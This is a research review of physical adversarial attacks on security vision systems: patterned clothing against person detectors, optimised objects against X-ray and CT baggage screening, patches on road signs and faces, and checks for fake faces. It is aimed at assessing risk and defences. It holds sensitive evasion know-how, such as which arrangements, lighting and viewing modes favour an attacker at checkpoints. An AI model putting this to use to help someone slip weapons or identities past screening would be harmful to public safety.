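Suppose a detector misses the wearer in 75% of frames, about the rate in the physical tests by Huang and colleagues. The wearer crosses the camera's view in four seconds, which gives 100 frames, and a single detection raises an alarm. If each frame were a separate draw, the chance of crossing unseen would be

$$0.75^{100} \approx 3 \times 10^{-13}$$

or about one in three trillion. The system would look almost unbeatable. Yet doubling the frame rate would make the chance smaller still, although the extra frames would show nearly the same pose in the same light. Neighbouring frames aren't separate draws.

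Now suppose that the result changes only once a second, when the wearer's pose or angle has changed enough to matter. The detector still misses 75% of frames, but the wearer has to be lucky only four times:

$$0.75^{4} \approx 0.32$$

Assuming the detection result changes every second, the wearer would get past in about one crossing in three. The chance would be 10% if the result changed every half second, and 75% if it never changed during the crossing. The right interval will depend on the clothing, the detector and how the person moves.

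Physical tests support the idea that misses cluster in consecutive frames. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a camera in an approaching car filmed a person with a printed patch on their chest. YOLOv4-tiny, a small detector, missed the person continuously for more than two seconds, from 4 metres away until contact. It detected them reliably when they held blank paper. The effects of posture and viewing angle also suggest that misses cluster, since a person's posture and angle to the camera usually stay similar for many frames.

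Clustering can also help the defender if the system waits for several detections before it raises an alarm. The corridor test of face masks, for example, required recognition in seven frames out of ten. If each frame had an independent 30% chance of recognition, any given set of ten would meet that rule only about 1% of the time. Yet the software identified most people wearing masks that left them recognisable in about 30% of frames, which suggests that the successful frames were clustered.

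### Adding cameras

A second camera helps more if it differs from the first. If each camera had a 32% chance of missing the wearer for the whole crossing and their errors were unrelated, both would miss the wearer about 10% of the time. But neighbouring cameras with the same detector film the same clothes from similar angles, so they will often both miss the wearer, and the real figure could be much closer to 32%.

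A camera on the other side of the person could detect the wearer from behind, where the pattern has blind spots. A different type of detector could also help. In simulation, patterns optimised on YOLO models worked against Faster R-CNN in only 4% to 30% of cases. Huang and colleagues recommend overlapping cameras for this reason, but they have not tested their clothing against a surveillance system that combines several views.

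They also recommend cameras that look down at more than 45 degrees, because the head and shoulders then hide part of the pattern. Their own simulation only weakly supports this advice, since the pattern still worked almost every time at angles up to 60 degrees. Its success rate fell to 57% only when the camera was almost directly overhead.

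## Does the same weakness exist in X-ray baggage screening?

Small objects packed in a bag can mislead software that looks for knives in flat X-ray images. Researchers showed this in 2023 on real scans, but they did not test detection software used at working checkpoints. European airports have since begun to combine three-dimensional scanners with automated detection, and there appear to be no published physical tests of this attack on the combined systems. The lack of published tests matters because the new software allows airports to stop showing officers the image of every bag.

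### Why a printed pattern does nothing

A camera records light reflected from surfaces, so ink on a shirt changes the picture. An X-ray scanner sends a beam through the bag and measures how much of it comes out on the other side. For a single material, the remaining intensity is

$$I = I_0 \, e^{-\mu x}$$

where $I_0$ is the intensity of the beam as it enters, $x$ is the thickness of the material, and $\mu$ is the attenuation coefficient, which describes how strongly the material weakens the beam. The coefficient depends on the material's density and on the atoms in it. Surface colour does not appear in the formula.

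If a material has an attenuation coefficient of 0.5 per centimetre, a block 2 cm thick lets through $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the beam. A 0.01 mm layer of ink with the same coefficient lets through 99.95%. The patterned shirts from the camera experiments would therefore look almost the same as plain ones in a scan.

When objects overlap in an X-ray scan, the shares of the beam they let through multiply. A book that lets through half the beam and a laptop that lets through a fifth together let through a tenth. *STING-BEE* (2025), which describes a model that answers questions about baggage scans, uses this rule to make training images by multiplying the image of a threat item with that of an ordinary bag, pixel by pixel.

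A single measurement can't distinguish a thick piece of light material from a thin piece of dense material. Five centimetres with a coefficient of 0.2 and half a centimetre with a coefficient of 2 both let through 37% of the X-rays. Many scanners therefore use two X-ray energies. *CRaFT-XDet* (Hossain, Mahin and colleagues, 2026) explains that attenuation depends strongly on the material's atomic number at the lower energy and mainly on its density at the higher energy. The scanner compares the two measurements to colour the image by type of material, for example orange for clothes and plastics and blue for metals. A detector can use these false colours to identify an object's type of material, whatever its surface looks like, so an attack on the detector needs a solid object in the bag.

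### The first physical test

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) reported the first physical study of this kind in *X-Adv*, a USENIX Security conference paper. They optimised small objects with a method similar to the one for printed patches, using a simulation of how a scanner renders them. They then had the objects made, packed them in boxes with ordinary belongings and a blade, and scanned the boxes with a commercial machine of a type common at stations and airports. The researchers ruled out the possibility that the objects merely hid the blade from the X-rays, which would have revealed nothing about the software.

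They collected 80 such scans and ran them through three detectors trained on images from the same machine. DOAM and LIM are research models designed for X-ray images, and Faster R-CNN is a general-purpose detector. The table gives mAP in percent.

| Contents of the box | DOAM | LIM | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial objects | 91.4 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Objects in the arrangement that most favours the attack | 33.2 | 29.5 | 24.7 |
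| The same, after small shifts and turns | 51.0 | 51.4 | 57.4 |
| Objects placed at random | 76.2 | 77.3 | 75.6 |

The attack depended heavily on the arrangement. Small movements, like those that might occur when someone lifts a bag onto a belt, removed between a quarter and half of its effect. With random placement, mAP fell by only 15 to 20 percentage points.

Even that smaller fall may not be entirely due to the optimisation, because the physical test had no control with ordinary objects of the same size. In the digital tests, which had such a control, unoptimised objects lowered mAP by 6 to 12 points, depending on the detector, and optimised ones by 42 to 53. Clutter alone could therefore explain part of the fall with random placement, but not the much larger falls in the most favourable arrangement.

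The researchers had computed the objects on a separately trained version of DOAM, so the attack had to transfer to the detectors in the physical test. They had also calibrated their simulation on one commercial scanner and scanned the boxes with another, and the attack still worked. But all the detectors in the study were built on the same image-recognition network, VGG-16, a 2014 design, which probably made transfer easier, as with face recognition models. In the digital tests on knives, an attack reduced mAP to 19–23% on the detector it was computed for and to 27–55% on the others.

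Liu and colleagues describe the target as a commercial inspection system, but only the scanner was commercial. Its maker keeps the detection software secret, so they tested Faster R-CNN instead. How the maker's software would have performed on the 80 scans is unknown.

### Wrong labels and missed knives

The fall in mAP in the physical tests can also overstate how often the detector missed knives. The researchers mainly optimised their objects to make the detector give any wrong label, so mistaking one type of knife for another counted as a success and lowered mAP. At a checkpoint, either label would lead an officer to examine the bag.

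In a digital test, they compared this attack with a second version, which aimed to make the detector treat prohibited items as background. The second version looked weaker by the usual measure, leaving DOAM's mAP at 38.8%, compared with 23.1% for the first. But it made the detector miss 1,632 items, 28% more than the 1,274 missed with the first, so it would be more useful to someone trying to carry a knife through a checkpoint. The researchers don't report how many items the detector missed in the physical test.

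The effect also varied between items. In the most favourable physical arrangement, DOAM's average precision fell from 84% to 66% for one type of blade and from 83% to 3% for another. In digital tests on a dataset of everyday objects, laptop detection hardly changed, staying above 94% with every detector. The researchers suggest that an item which fills much of the image gives the detector plenty of other information to use.

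### Preparing detectors for the attack

Liu and colleagues tried three defences. The first, data augmentation, involved adding simple patches to some of the training images so that irrelevant objects would disrupt the detector less. In digital tests, this raised DOAM's mAP under attack from 23.1% to 46.7%, while its mAP on ordinary images stayed at about 74%.

The second defence was adversarial training, in which the detector learns from attacked images. It was tested on a version of a model called SSD, a different detector from the one used for the first defence. Training on *X-Adv* attacks raised SSD's score under attack from 19.2% to 53.5%. Training on faint digital noise gave little protection, presumably because noise spread over a whole image has little in common with a solid object in one place.

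Both defences also helped on real scans. Augmentation raised mAP under attack from 33.2% to 51.2%, and adversarial training raised it to 59.2%, while mAP on ordinary scans stayed above 90%. Even adversarial training therefore recovered less than half of the mAP lost to the attack.

The third defence was a separate classifier that looks for signs of an attack. The researchers trained it on objects made by an older method and tested it on objects made by their own. It classified only 57% to 77% of images correctly, and they concluded that it does not generalise. However, when given a random attacked image and a random clean one, it scored the attacked image higher in 97% to 99% of cases. It therefore separated the two kinds of image quite well but used the wrong cut-off, and a better one might have made it accurate enough to be useful. Even so, attacks on real checkpoints would be very rare,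 so most alarms would be false, as with morph detection.

The researchers published a dataset called XAD so that others could test their detectors. It contains 4,537 ordinary scans for training and 1,050 scans for testing. The test scans show 210 packed boxes, each scanned once without adversarial objects and four times with increasingly severe attacks. DOAM's mAP fell from 91.7% on the clean scans to 73.0% under the mildest attack and 27.5% under the most severe.

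The researchers disclosed their results and defences to two providers of X-ray inspection systems and to a user at an airport checkpoint. They also argued that it would still be hard to get a prohibited item through, because human inspectors help to check the luggage. This argument assumes that an officer sees the image. It was reasonable in 2023, because an object optimised to mislead a neural network does not make a knife look any less like a knife to an officer.

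### Computed tomography

Airports are replacing flat X-ray images with computed tomography (CT). A CT scanner measures the beam from many directions around the bag and calculates the attenuation coefficient at each point inside it.

A small example shows why scanning from more directions helps. Suppose a slice of a bag has four cells in two rows. In one bag, the top row has the values 3 and 1 and the bottom row 1 and 3. In another, all four cells have the value 2. Beams along the rows and columns give sums of 4 for both bags, but beams along the two diagonals give 6 and 2 for the first bag and 4 and 4 for the second. A real scanner solves a much larger version of this problem.

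The result is a three-dimensional image that separates objects that would overlap in a flat one. *Multi-Class 3D Object Detection Within Volumetric 3D Computed Tomography Baggage Security Screening* (2020) names overlap and clutter as the main drawbacks of flat images. Passengers can also leave laptops and liquids in their bags, as *Contraband Materials Detection Within Volumetric 3D Computed Tomography Baggage Security Screening Imagery* (2020) notes.

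### Software that decides which images people see

CT scanners for cabin baggage already came with certified software for detecting explosives. Automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS) add a search for weapons and similar objects. Smiths Detection, one of the large scanner makers, lists firearms, knives, scissors, axes, grenades, blasting caps, ammunition and blunt objects on its product page *APIDS*.

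National approvals came before European certification. The Netherlands approved the Smiths software in October 2024 (Bielby, 2024, *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection's automated detection algorithm*). In January 2026, the software company SeeTrue (2026) announced the first certification by the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body that runs common tests of security equipment, and Smiths followed in April.

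These approvals matter for the argument about human inspectors because they allow alarm-only viewing, in which an officer sees the image only if the scanner's explosives software or the APIDS raises an alarm. Otherwise the bag goes back to the passenger without anyone looking inside. The explosives software is a second check for bombs but not for knives, so an attacker with a knife would have to evade only the APIDS.

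Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adversarial object makes the software miss a knife in 60% of cases, and that an officer viewing the image unaided misses it in 20%. If an officer sees every image and their errors are independent of the software's, the knife gets through in 0.6 × 0.2, or 12% of cases. If officers see only the images that trigger an alarm, it gets through in at least 60%.

Alarm-only viewing is already in use. SeeTrue reports that throughput rose immediately at airports running its certified software this way, though it does not name them. Italy's civil aviation authority approved the Smiths system for use at all the country's airports, according to Passenger Terminal Today's *Smiths Detection wins ENAC certification for APIDS on Hi-Scan 6040 CTiX*, which describes alarm-only viewing as the purpose of the software. In *Improving Security Training Through Real-World Image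 Interpretation*, an article for Smiths, Simpson writes that AI now makes most routine screening decisions in many environments, and that screeners increasingly step in only when the system is uncertain. A successful attack would make the software treat the bag as harmless, with no uncertainty to prompt a screener to step in.

An airport that installs an APIDS does not have to work this way. Frankfurt uses one on more than 50 CT scanners across all its terminals, and Passenger Terminal Today's *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* describes it as an aid to staff, who make the final decision about the items it finds. Where officers still look at every image, the 2023 argument largely holds. It would be weaker if officers came to rely on the software and searched less carefully when it marked nothing. In June 2025, the Swiss research centre CASRA ran an eye-tracking experiment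 on how an APIDS changes the way officers search an image, but it had not yet analysed the data when it announced the study in *June 2025 experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025).

### What the certification list shows

The public list updated on 28 July (ECAC, 2026) has two entries: SeeTrue's software on Analogic and Rapiscan scanners, and Smiths software on Smiths scanners. Both meet Standard 1 and work with CT images.

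Each entry names the scanner, the version of the algorithm and even the trays in which passengers place their bags. Italy's authority, for instance, evaluated two further types of tray before it approved them. An airport can therefore check whether it is running the configuration that passed. The list gives no detection or false alarm rates and does not mention adversarial objects, so a reader can't tell how often a certified system misses an ordinary knife, or whether the testers ever tried to mislead one.

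### From flat images to three dimensions

The 2023 study tested flat images of a few types of blade, so it does not show that anyone could mislead a certified CT system. There is still reason to expect some weakness, because published detectors for CT images are also neural networks, often extended from those for flat images. Wang and Bhowmik (2020), in *On the Evaluation of Prohibited Item Classification and Detection*, extended such networks to three dimensions and reached a mean average precision (mAP) of about 76% for bottles and 88% for handguns. Such networks may learn brittle patterns from three-dimensional training data, as they do from photographs.

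A CT image separates the knife from its surroundings, which gives the detector a cleaner view of it. This might weaken an attack but would not necessarily stop it, since the objects in the flat images did not work by covering the blade. An attacker would also have to predict how the scanner's software reconstructs an object from hundreds of measurements. Only a test could show how much these obstacles matter.

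*Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of X-ray scanners in use, at sites from customs posts to stadiums, still produce flat images, because CT is slower and much more expensive. It also reports that human operators still do most of the inspection. The evidence for the attack is therefore strongest for the scanners whose images people are most likely to look at. That evidence is missing for CT scanners, which are used at the newest airport checkpoints and have brought in alarm-only viewing.

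### Research since 2023

Most later work on the reliability of these detectors concerns accidental problems, especially differences between scanners. Scanners from different makers show the same bag in different colours and with different sharpness. *ALDI-ray* (2025) reports that these differences significantly reduce detector performance on a dataset collected with three scanners, and adapts a training method to compensate. The differences might also protect a checkpoint if they make an attack designed for another scanner fail, although the 2023 attack still worked after one such change.

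Deliberate attacks have received less attention. Cani and colleagues compared ten detectors on six public datasets but left out the 2023 dataset of adversarial scans, which they list as available. Hossain and colleagues cite *X-Adv* as evidence that good detectors remain vulnerable, and present a new detector that they call robust. Its mAP was 93.9% on the dataset they trained it on and 88.5% on a second one. These scores are only roughly comparable because the two datasets label different items.

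They trained this detector on images with random blur, noise and masked areas, but report no test against an adversarial object. Resistance to random disturbances is poor evidence of resistance to an attack. In the 2023 digital tests, DOAM's mAP fell by 6 points with unoptimised objects and by 51 points with objects designed to mislead it.

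## Do laboratory results carry over to systems in use?

Adversarial patches usually work less well outside the conditions their designers simulated. The drop in effectiveness varies so much between studies that nobody can apply a standard correction to laboratory results. The largest test on commercial products involved cars that read road signs. Of the 30 combinations attempted, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. There appears to be no public record of an offender using a patch against a border, airport or police system.

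### What changes at a checkpoint

Researchers choose the model they test and often set its match threshold. An attacker at a passport gate doesn't know the model or the threshold, and has little chance to experiment because a failed attempt sends them to an officer.

Researchers also control the light in their experiments, whereas the light in an airport hall with windows changes through the day. In bright light, the success rate of the enrolment attack described earlier fell from over 80% to nearly 10%. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), using images filmed with a phone, reports that a patch against an object detector also became less effective as the light grew brighter. The patch was less effective at a distance too, with the detector's average precision rising from 60% close to the patch to 85% at 9 metres.

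Image quality checks could help or hinder an attacker. Software may reject a picture if something covers part of the face, which would stop some patches before they reached the recognition model. But the checks also select sharp, well-lit frames, in which a printed pattern keeps more of its detail. As explained earlier, taking repeated pictures helps an impersonator but hinders someone trying to avoid recognition.

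Laboratory trials rarely include an officer watching the subject. An officer at a staffed desk would notice face paint, a sticker across the brow or a phone held to the mouth, and can ask the traveller to remove it.

### Printed patches in ordinary places

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) compared digital patches with photographs of printed ones. The researchers optimised 60 patches to make object detectors report something that was not there, such as an apple, a suitcase or a person. They printed each patch about 25 cm wide, and 20 volunteers used their phones to take 1,011 photographs of the patches in public places, indoors and outdoors. For the digital versions, the researchers pasted the patches into ordinary image files.

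The table gives the share of patches that caused each detector to report an object.

| Detector | Intended object, digital | Intended object, photographed | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 24% | 11% | 77% | 38% |
| SSD | 9% | 2% | 65% | 17% |
| RetinaNet | 27% | 4% | 76% | 31% |

These averages include patches optimised for other detectors. Patches used against the detector they were designed for usually had a higher rate for the intended object in digital images, but that rate also fell in photographs, from 50% to 17% on Faster R-CNN, from 23% to 6% on SSD and from 39% to 3% on RetinaNet.

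Printing and lighting may not explain the whole drop, because the patches also filled less of the picture in the photographs, generally about 2%, compared with 5% to 25% in the digital images. Among patches designed for Faster R-CNN that filled less than a tenth of the picture, the detector reported the intended object in 15% of photographs but only 7% of digital images. However, it reported an object of any kind about half as often in the photographs as in the digital images.

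The detectors often misclassified square patches as kites, and in the digital images they misclassified round ones as doughnuts. A plain, brightly coloured card might cause some of the same errors. The volunteers did not photograph a card like this, so the figures for "any object" do not show how much the optimised pattern contributed to the errors.

Other researchers have since used the photographs to test defences. *Segment and Complete* (2021) added exact outlines of the patches, which help test software that finds and removes patches.

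### Patches rendered onto real road signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, used simulation to test far more scenes than volunteers could photograph. They took 14,651 road signs from street photographs and calculated how a patch stuck to each sign would look. Their software tilts and scales the patch to fit the sign, then adjusts its pixel values to the light:

$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

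Here $P$ is the original patch and $P'$ is its appearance in the scene. The software estimates the contrast $\alpha$ and the brightness $\beta$ from the sign's colours. On a shaded sign, for example, $\alpha$ might be 0.4 and $\beta$ 0.1. Black (0) then becomes 0.1 and white (1) becomes 0.5, so the pattern keeps only 40% of its contrast.

Earlier studies had often pasted a drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds, so the researchers ran that test as well. They had full knowledge of the detectors. An attack succeeded if the detector missed or misclassified a sign it had recognised without the patch. Each cell gives the success rate on drawn signs, then on real ones.

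| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (25 × 25 cm) | 73% → 39% | 89% → 39% | 57% → 28% |
| Medium (25 × 50 cm) | 88% → 56% | 91% → 53% | 73% → 38% |
| Large (two of 25 × 50 cm) | 99.6% → 82% | 100% → 86% | 96% → 84% |

Lighting mattered more than the angle of the sign. Without the lighting adjustment, the attack success rate rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. The kinds of sign easiest to attack in the simple test were not reliably the easiest in the realistic one, so subtracting a fixed amount from the simple result would misestimate the realistic success rate for many signs.

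Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than people had believed. This conclusion fits small stickers best, since the large patches still succeeded on more than 80% of signs. It may not apply to patterned clothing, which can cover most of a person's body.

*REAP* is still a simulation. It measured success rates on rendered images, although it checked its realism against 44 photographs of printed patches on 11 signs, taken in four scenes with different lighting.

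### Where simulations go wrong

A simulation can get the average roughly right but be badly wrong about particular views. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each from many positions. They knew the classifier they were attacking. They then predicted the results with two simulations. One warped a flat image of the patch and pasted it into the scene. The other built a three-dimensional model of the scene from photographs and attached the patch to the object's surface.

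The table shows the attack success rate for some of the views and for all of them together.

| Distance and viewing angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | Three-dimensional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 60% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 m, over 45° | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 25% | 14% | 42% |
| All views | 45% | 52% | 46% |

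In close views from the side, the pasted patch seemed to work most of the time, while the printed one almost never did. The overall averages differ by only seven points because the pasted patch did worse than the printed one in several other views. The three-dimensional model was more accurate up close but overestimated success beyond 3 metres, where the patch fills few pixels.

The printed patch succeeded in 67% of steep-angle views at 1 to 3 metres. The test used only seven objects, so this rate may reflect which ones the researchers happened to photograph from those positions.

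Some researchers report much smaller drops in success rate. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes patches that kept high success rates after printing and in real driving scenes. Simulation can help an attacker choose between patterns even when it predicts the wrong success rate. In the face paint study, the three patterns ranked in the same order on generated images and on real faces.

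### A test on commercial products

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested patches meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from the cameras of four car models from best-selling US brands. They did not know the cars' recognition models, so they optimised the patches on public ones. No comparable test exists for passport gates.

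The researchers first repeated three published attacks on the original models. They achieved success rates of 61% to 99%, close to the published figures or better, so they had copied the attacks properly. They then tried 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car. Only two worked, an overall success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Those two worked every time, so a low average does not mean that every product is safe.

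The cars' memory may explain part of the difference. Once a car detects a sign, it stores the sign in memory until it has driven past. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed every time the car could detect the sign, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once. When Wang and colleagues included this memory in their calculations, the success rates of some attacks fell from about 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

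A police system that raises an alert after a single match is harder to dodge for the same reason.

### What a sound trial needs

Bagley and colleagues argue that most physical tests of patches are unsystematic and that researchers often report isolated successes. To compare patches fairly, they put a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures in a laboratory with controlled light. The screen showed each patch in the same place, and a camera filmed it from 2 to 9 metres away and from several angles.

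The tests also included a blank screen and random noise as controls, which mattered because the detector became less certain about distant figures even without an adversarial patch. The strength of the optimised patches changed suddenly and erratically from one distance to the next, so a trial at a single distance could make a patch look much better or worse than it is.

The fairest comparison subtracts the failures that occur with a random pattern of the same size in the same place, as the face paint study does. Yuan and Zhang instead subtract the failures that occur with no patch, so their figure also includes the effect of covering part of the object.

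Cardboard figures make the comparison fair, but they do not walk or turn their heads. A trial meant to predict performance at a checkpoint also needs many different people moving as travellers do.

The success rate should distinguish between failing to recognise a face and failing to find a usable one. For example, two patches might each prevent a match in 50 of 100 trials, but the software might find a face in all 50 of those pictures with the first patch and find no face in 40 of them with the second. At a gate, the second patch would probably lead to a request to face the camera or remove the item. At a street camera, neither patch would raise an alert, but a scarf might work as well as the second. In the corridor test of face masks, the software still detected a face behind the adversarial mask, which Biometric Update notes would avoid raising suspicion.

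### How much can 25 trials show?

In the commercial camera test, the more successful of the new patches worked in 56% of trials, twice the 28% rate of an older mask pattern. How strongly this supports an improvement depends on the number of independent trials.

If each figure came from 25 independent trials, the patches would have succeeded 14 and 7 times. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with such a result. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is

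$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of trials and $z$ is 1.96. The intervals are about 37% to 73% for the new patch and 14% to 48% for the older one.

The intervals overlap, so both patches could have the same true success rate of, say, 42%, but they could also differ. By Fisher's exact test, which compares the two results directly, equally good patches would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. This is some evidence of a difference, but it does not meet the usual 5% standard.

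Leonenkova and colleagues ran more trials than this: five volunteers each tried five patches per method, five times each, for a total of 125. If those trials were independent, the intervals would narrow to 47–64% and 21–36% and no longer overlap. However, repeated trials on one person tend to give similar results, because the face and the stored photograph stay the same. A standard formula estimates how many independent trials would give as much information:

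$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials per person, and $\rho$ measures how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 25 trials per person and a $\rho$ of 0.2, the 125 trials would give about as much information as 22 independent ones. The value of $\rho$ in this test is unknown. The same volunteers tried every method, so comparing the methods person by person would reduce the uncertainty, but the published table contains only averages.

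Recruiting more people therefore reduces uncertainty more than repeating trials on the same few. In the corridor test, the system identified one of 30 people in the adversarial mask and at least 25 of 30 in each control mask. Counting each person once gives confidence intervals of about 1–17% for one of 30 and 66–93% for 25 of 30, which are far apart.

### The public record

The known cases are demonstrations and exercises. In August 2026, TechSpot reported that Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, had helped cover a Toyota with a computed pattern and drive it past a Flock surveillance camera. Swearingen said the test had proved that the pattern worked. He told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he had tested, but was still looking for one pattern that worked on many models. Someone who does not know which model a camera uses would need such a pattern.

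Shoppers can already buy adversarial clothing. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* repeats a warning from the technology site Digital Trends that a controlled test on one model cannot prove that a garment will defeat face recognition in public. Sales figures would therefore be a poor measure of how many people avoid recognition.

MITRE, a US research organisation, attacked a commercial face identification service in what PromptRiskDB lists as an exercise. According to the database's entry, *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, MITRE's testers combined a physical attack with ordinary hacking techniques, such as finding valid accounts, to try to cause a specific misidentification. The exercise shows that a skilled team can include a physical attack in a larger operation, but not that a traveller could do the same at a gate.

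A patch that only prevents a face match would not help an impostor at a border check, because a failed match sends the traveller to an officer. In 2018, US border officials caught a man with a fake French passport two days after they began testing face matching at 14 airports. Hutson, in *Is That Guacamole Actually My Mother?*, suggested that adversarial glasses or a hat might have got him through, but he would have needed a pattern that matched him to the photograph the system expected.

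### Simpler ways to deceive a checkpoint

A traveller can use another person's genuine passport without knowing anything about the recognition model. In August 2026, a 20-year-old Sri Lankan man arrived at Warsaw airport with a Malaysian passport that its owner had reported lost. He had taped back one ear to look more like the photograph. Border guards noticed that his face and height did not match the document, and he later admitted that his own passport was in a suitcase (bb.lv, *Пограничники оказались ушлыми*, 2026).

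This disguise failed, but someone who naturally looks like the passport's owner can do without one and starts with a higher similarity score than a random stranger. A patch could in principle raise that score enough for a match, though officers could notice it.

A realistic silicone mask can change the apparent shape of the whole face, which a flat patch cannot do, and it doesn't depend on a weakness in one particular model. But the mask has to pass for skin with nearby staff, and resembling a specific person closely enough to match is harder than just looking like someone else.

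For someone who only wants to avoid recognition, covering the face is usually simpler than using an adversarial pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge this about their own face paint. But the covering has to hide enough of the face. In the corridor test, the system still identified most people wearing an ordinary disposable mask. A hat, dark glasses and a scarf would hide more and might look normal on a cold street, but staff at a passport gate would ask the traveller to remove them.

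Attacks with printed images can be simpler than an adversarial patch. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face* (2024) describes an attack in which printed photographs of faces are shown to the camera under altered light, and argues that the industry may worry more about accessible methods like this than about imperceptible changes. In a study that Biometric Update reported in 2026, researchers in Darmstadt fooled face detectors with T-shirts printed with ordinary faces. Such a shirt can make the software find a face on the wearer's chest, but it does not hide the wearer's real face.

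Airports also have weaknesses that involve no disguise. Regula, a company that sells identity checks, warns in its Airport Identity Risk Index 2026 that many airport systems read the data on a passport chip without checking the certificates that prove the chip is authentic, which could let a forger alter the photograph. Biometric Update's *Regula analysis highlights airport identity threats* also lists face morphing and deepfakes used during remote enrolment among the main risks, but does not mention adversarial patches.

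### What the missing reports mean

The argument that patches are a minor threat depends on these alternatives. An attacker who has to succeed on the first attempt has little reason to choose a method that depends on an unknown model, the lighting and the angle of the head. Patches also fail regularly even in laboratory tests, so if offenders often used them at staffed gates, officers should have caught some.

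But missing reports say much less about street cameras. Suppose officers at a gate notice and publicly report one attempt in five. The chance that 20 attempts would leave no report is

$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.01$$

or about 1%, so silence would be good evidence against frequent use. If a police camera led to a report for only one attempt in 1,000, the chance would be 98%, and silence would mean almost nothing. A successful dodge raises no alert, and anyone who later watches the video may see only an unusual shirt or mask.

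Successful impersonation at a gate is hard to discover because the system records a normal match. A failed attempt may not be recorded as a patch attack either. An officer might ask a traveller to take off patterned glasses and never learn what the pattern was for, whether or not the next picture matches.

Regula's index gives deepfake-assisted enrolment a risk score of 4 out of 10, rising to 7 by 2028, even though there are no publicly known cases in aviation. To learn how often its own cameras miss people wearing patches, a police force would have to send volunteers past the cameras wearing adversarial, random and ordinary patterns, and count the missed matches for each.

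## Do checks for fake faces catch patches?

Presentation attack detection (PAD) catches some kinds of fake face very reliably, but little public evidence shows how often it would catch an adversarial patch at a passport gate. PAD, also called liveness detection, checks that the camera is seeing a live, undisguised face. Someone wearing a patch is alive and shows mostly real skin, so many of the usual signs of a fake are missing. In the most comparable physical test, people wearing 3D-printed adversarial pieces got past phones and door systems with depth cameras in about half of their attempts.

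### What the checks look for

The simplest checks use an ordinary colour image. *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) describes software that looks for the odd textures and fine noise that printers and screens tend to leave in a picture, and for signs of life such as blinking. The edge of a sheet of paper or the fingers holding it can also reveal a photograph.

Some of this software also learns to estimate the depth of a face from colours alone, using training images in which developers have labelled each photograph or screen as flat. A depth camera instead measures the distance to each part of the face, for example by timing how long light takes to return. A photograph is flat however good the print, so the camera can reject it without examining its texture.

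A near-infrared camera shines light just beyond the visible range on the face and records the reflection. Real skin reflects this light differently from paper, screens and masks, so the image can reveal a fake that looks real to the eye.

In a challenge-response check, the system asks the person to do something a photograph cannot, such as blink or turn their head. Passive checks require no action from the person and suit places where people have to pass quickly.

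### Two error rates and one threshold

PAD has two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), or miss rate, is the share of attacks it accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), or false rejection rate, is the share of genuine faces it rejects.

The software gives each face a score, here from -1 for certainly genuine to 1 for certainly an attack, and rejects faces that score at or above a threshold $T$:

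$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{attacks scoring below } T}{\text{all attacks}}$$

$$\text{false rejection rate} = \frac{\text{genuine faces scoring } T \text{ or more}}{\text{all genuine faces}}$$

Suppose five genuine faces score -0.9, -0.8, -0.6, -0.3 and 0.2, and five attacks score -0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The operator can choose among these results:

| Threshold | Attacks missed | Genuine faces rejected |
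|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 0% | 40% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0% |

No threshold accepts every genuine face and rejects every attack, because one genuine face looks more suspicious than two of the attacks. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, expect passport gates to use a lenient threshold, since nearly all travellers are honest and somebody has to deal with each rejection. A bank might choose a strict one. Even at a false rejection rate of 1%, a gate that handles 10,000 travellers a day would send 100 honest people to an officer.

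### Why a patch is an awkward case

A person with a sticker on their forehead can still blink, turn their head and follow instructions. Turning might weaken the patch, as it did in some of the spectacle tests, but it would not make the face look fake. A thin sticker also adds almost no depth, while a phone held in front of the mouth would look like a flat slab to a depth camera. Whether a check catches the patch therefore depends partly on what carries the pattern.

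The small size of a patch can also hide it from software that judges the face as a whole. Suppose a detector scores each region of the face and averages the results. If a patch covers a tenth of the face and scores 0.9, while the remaining skin scores -0.9, the average is

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times (-0.9) = -0.72$$

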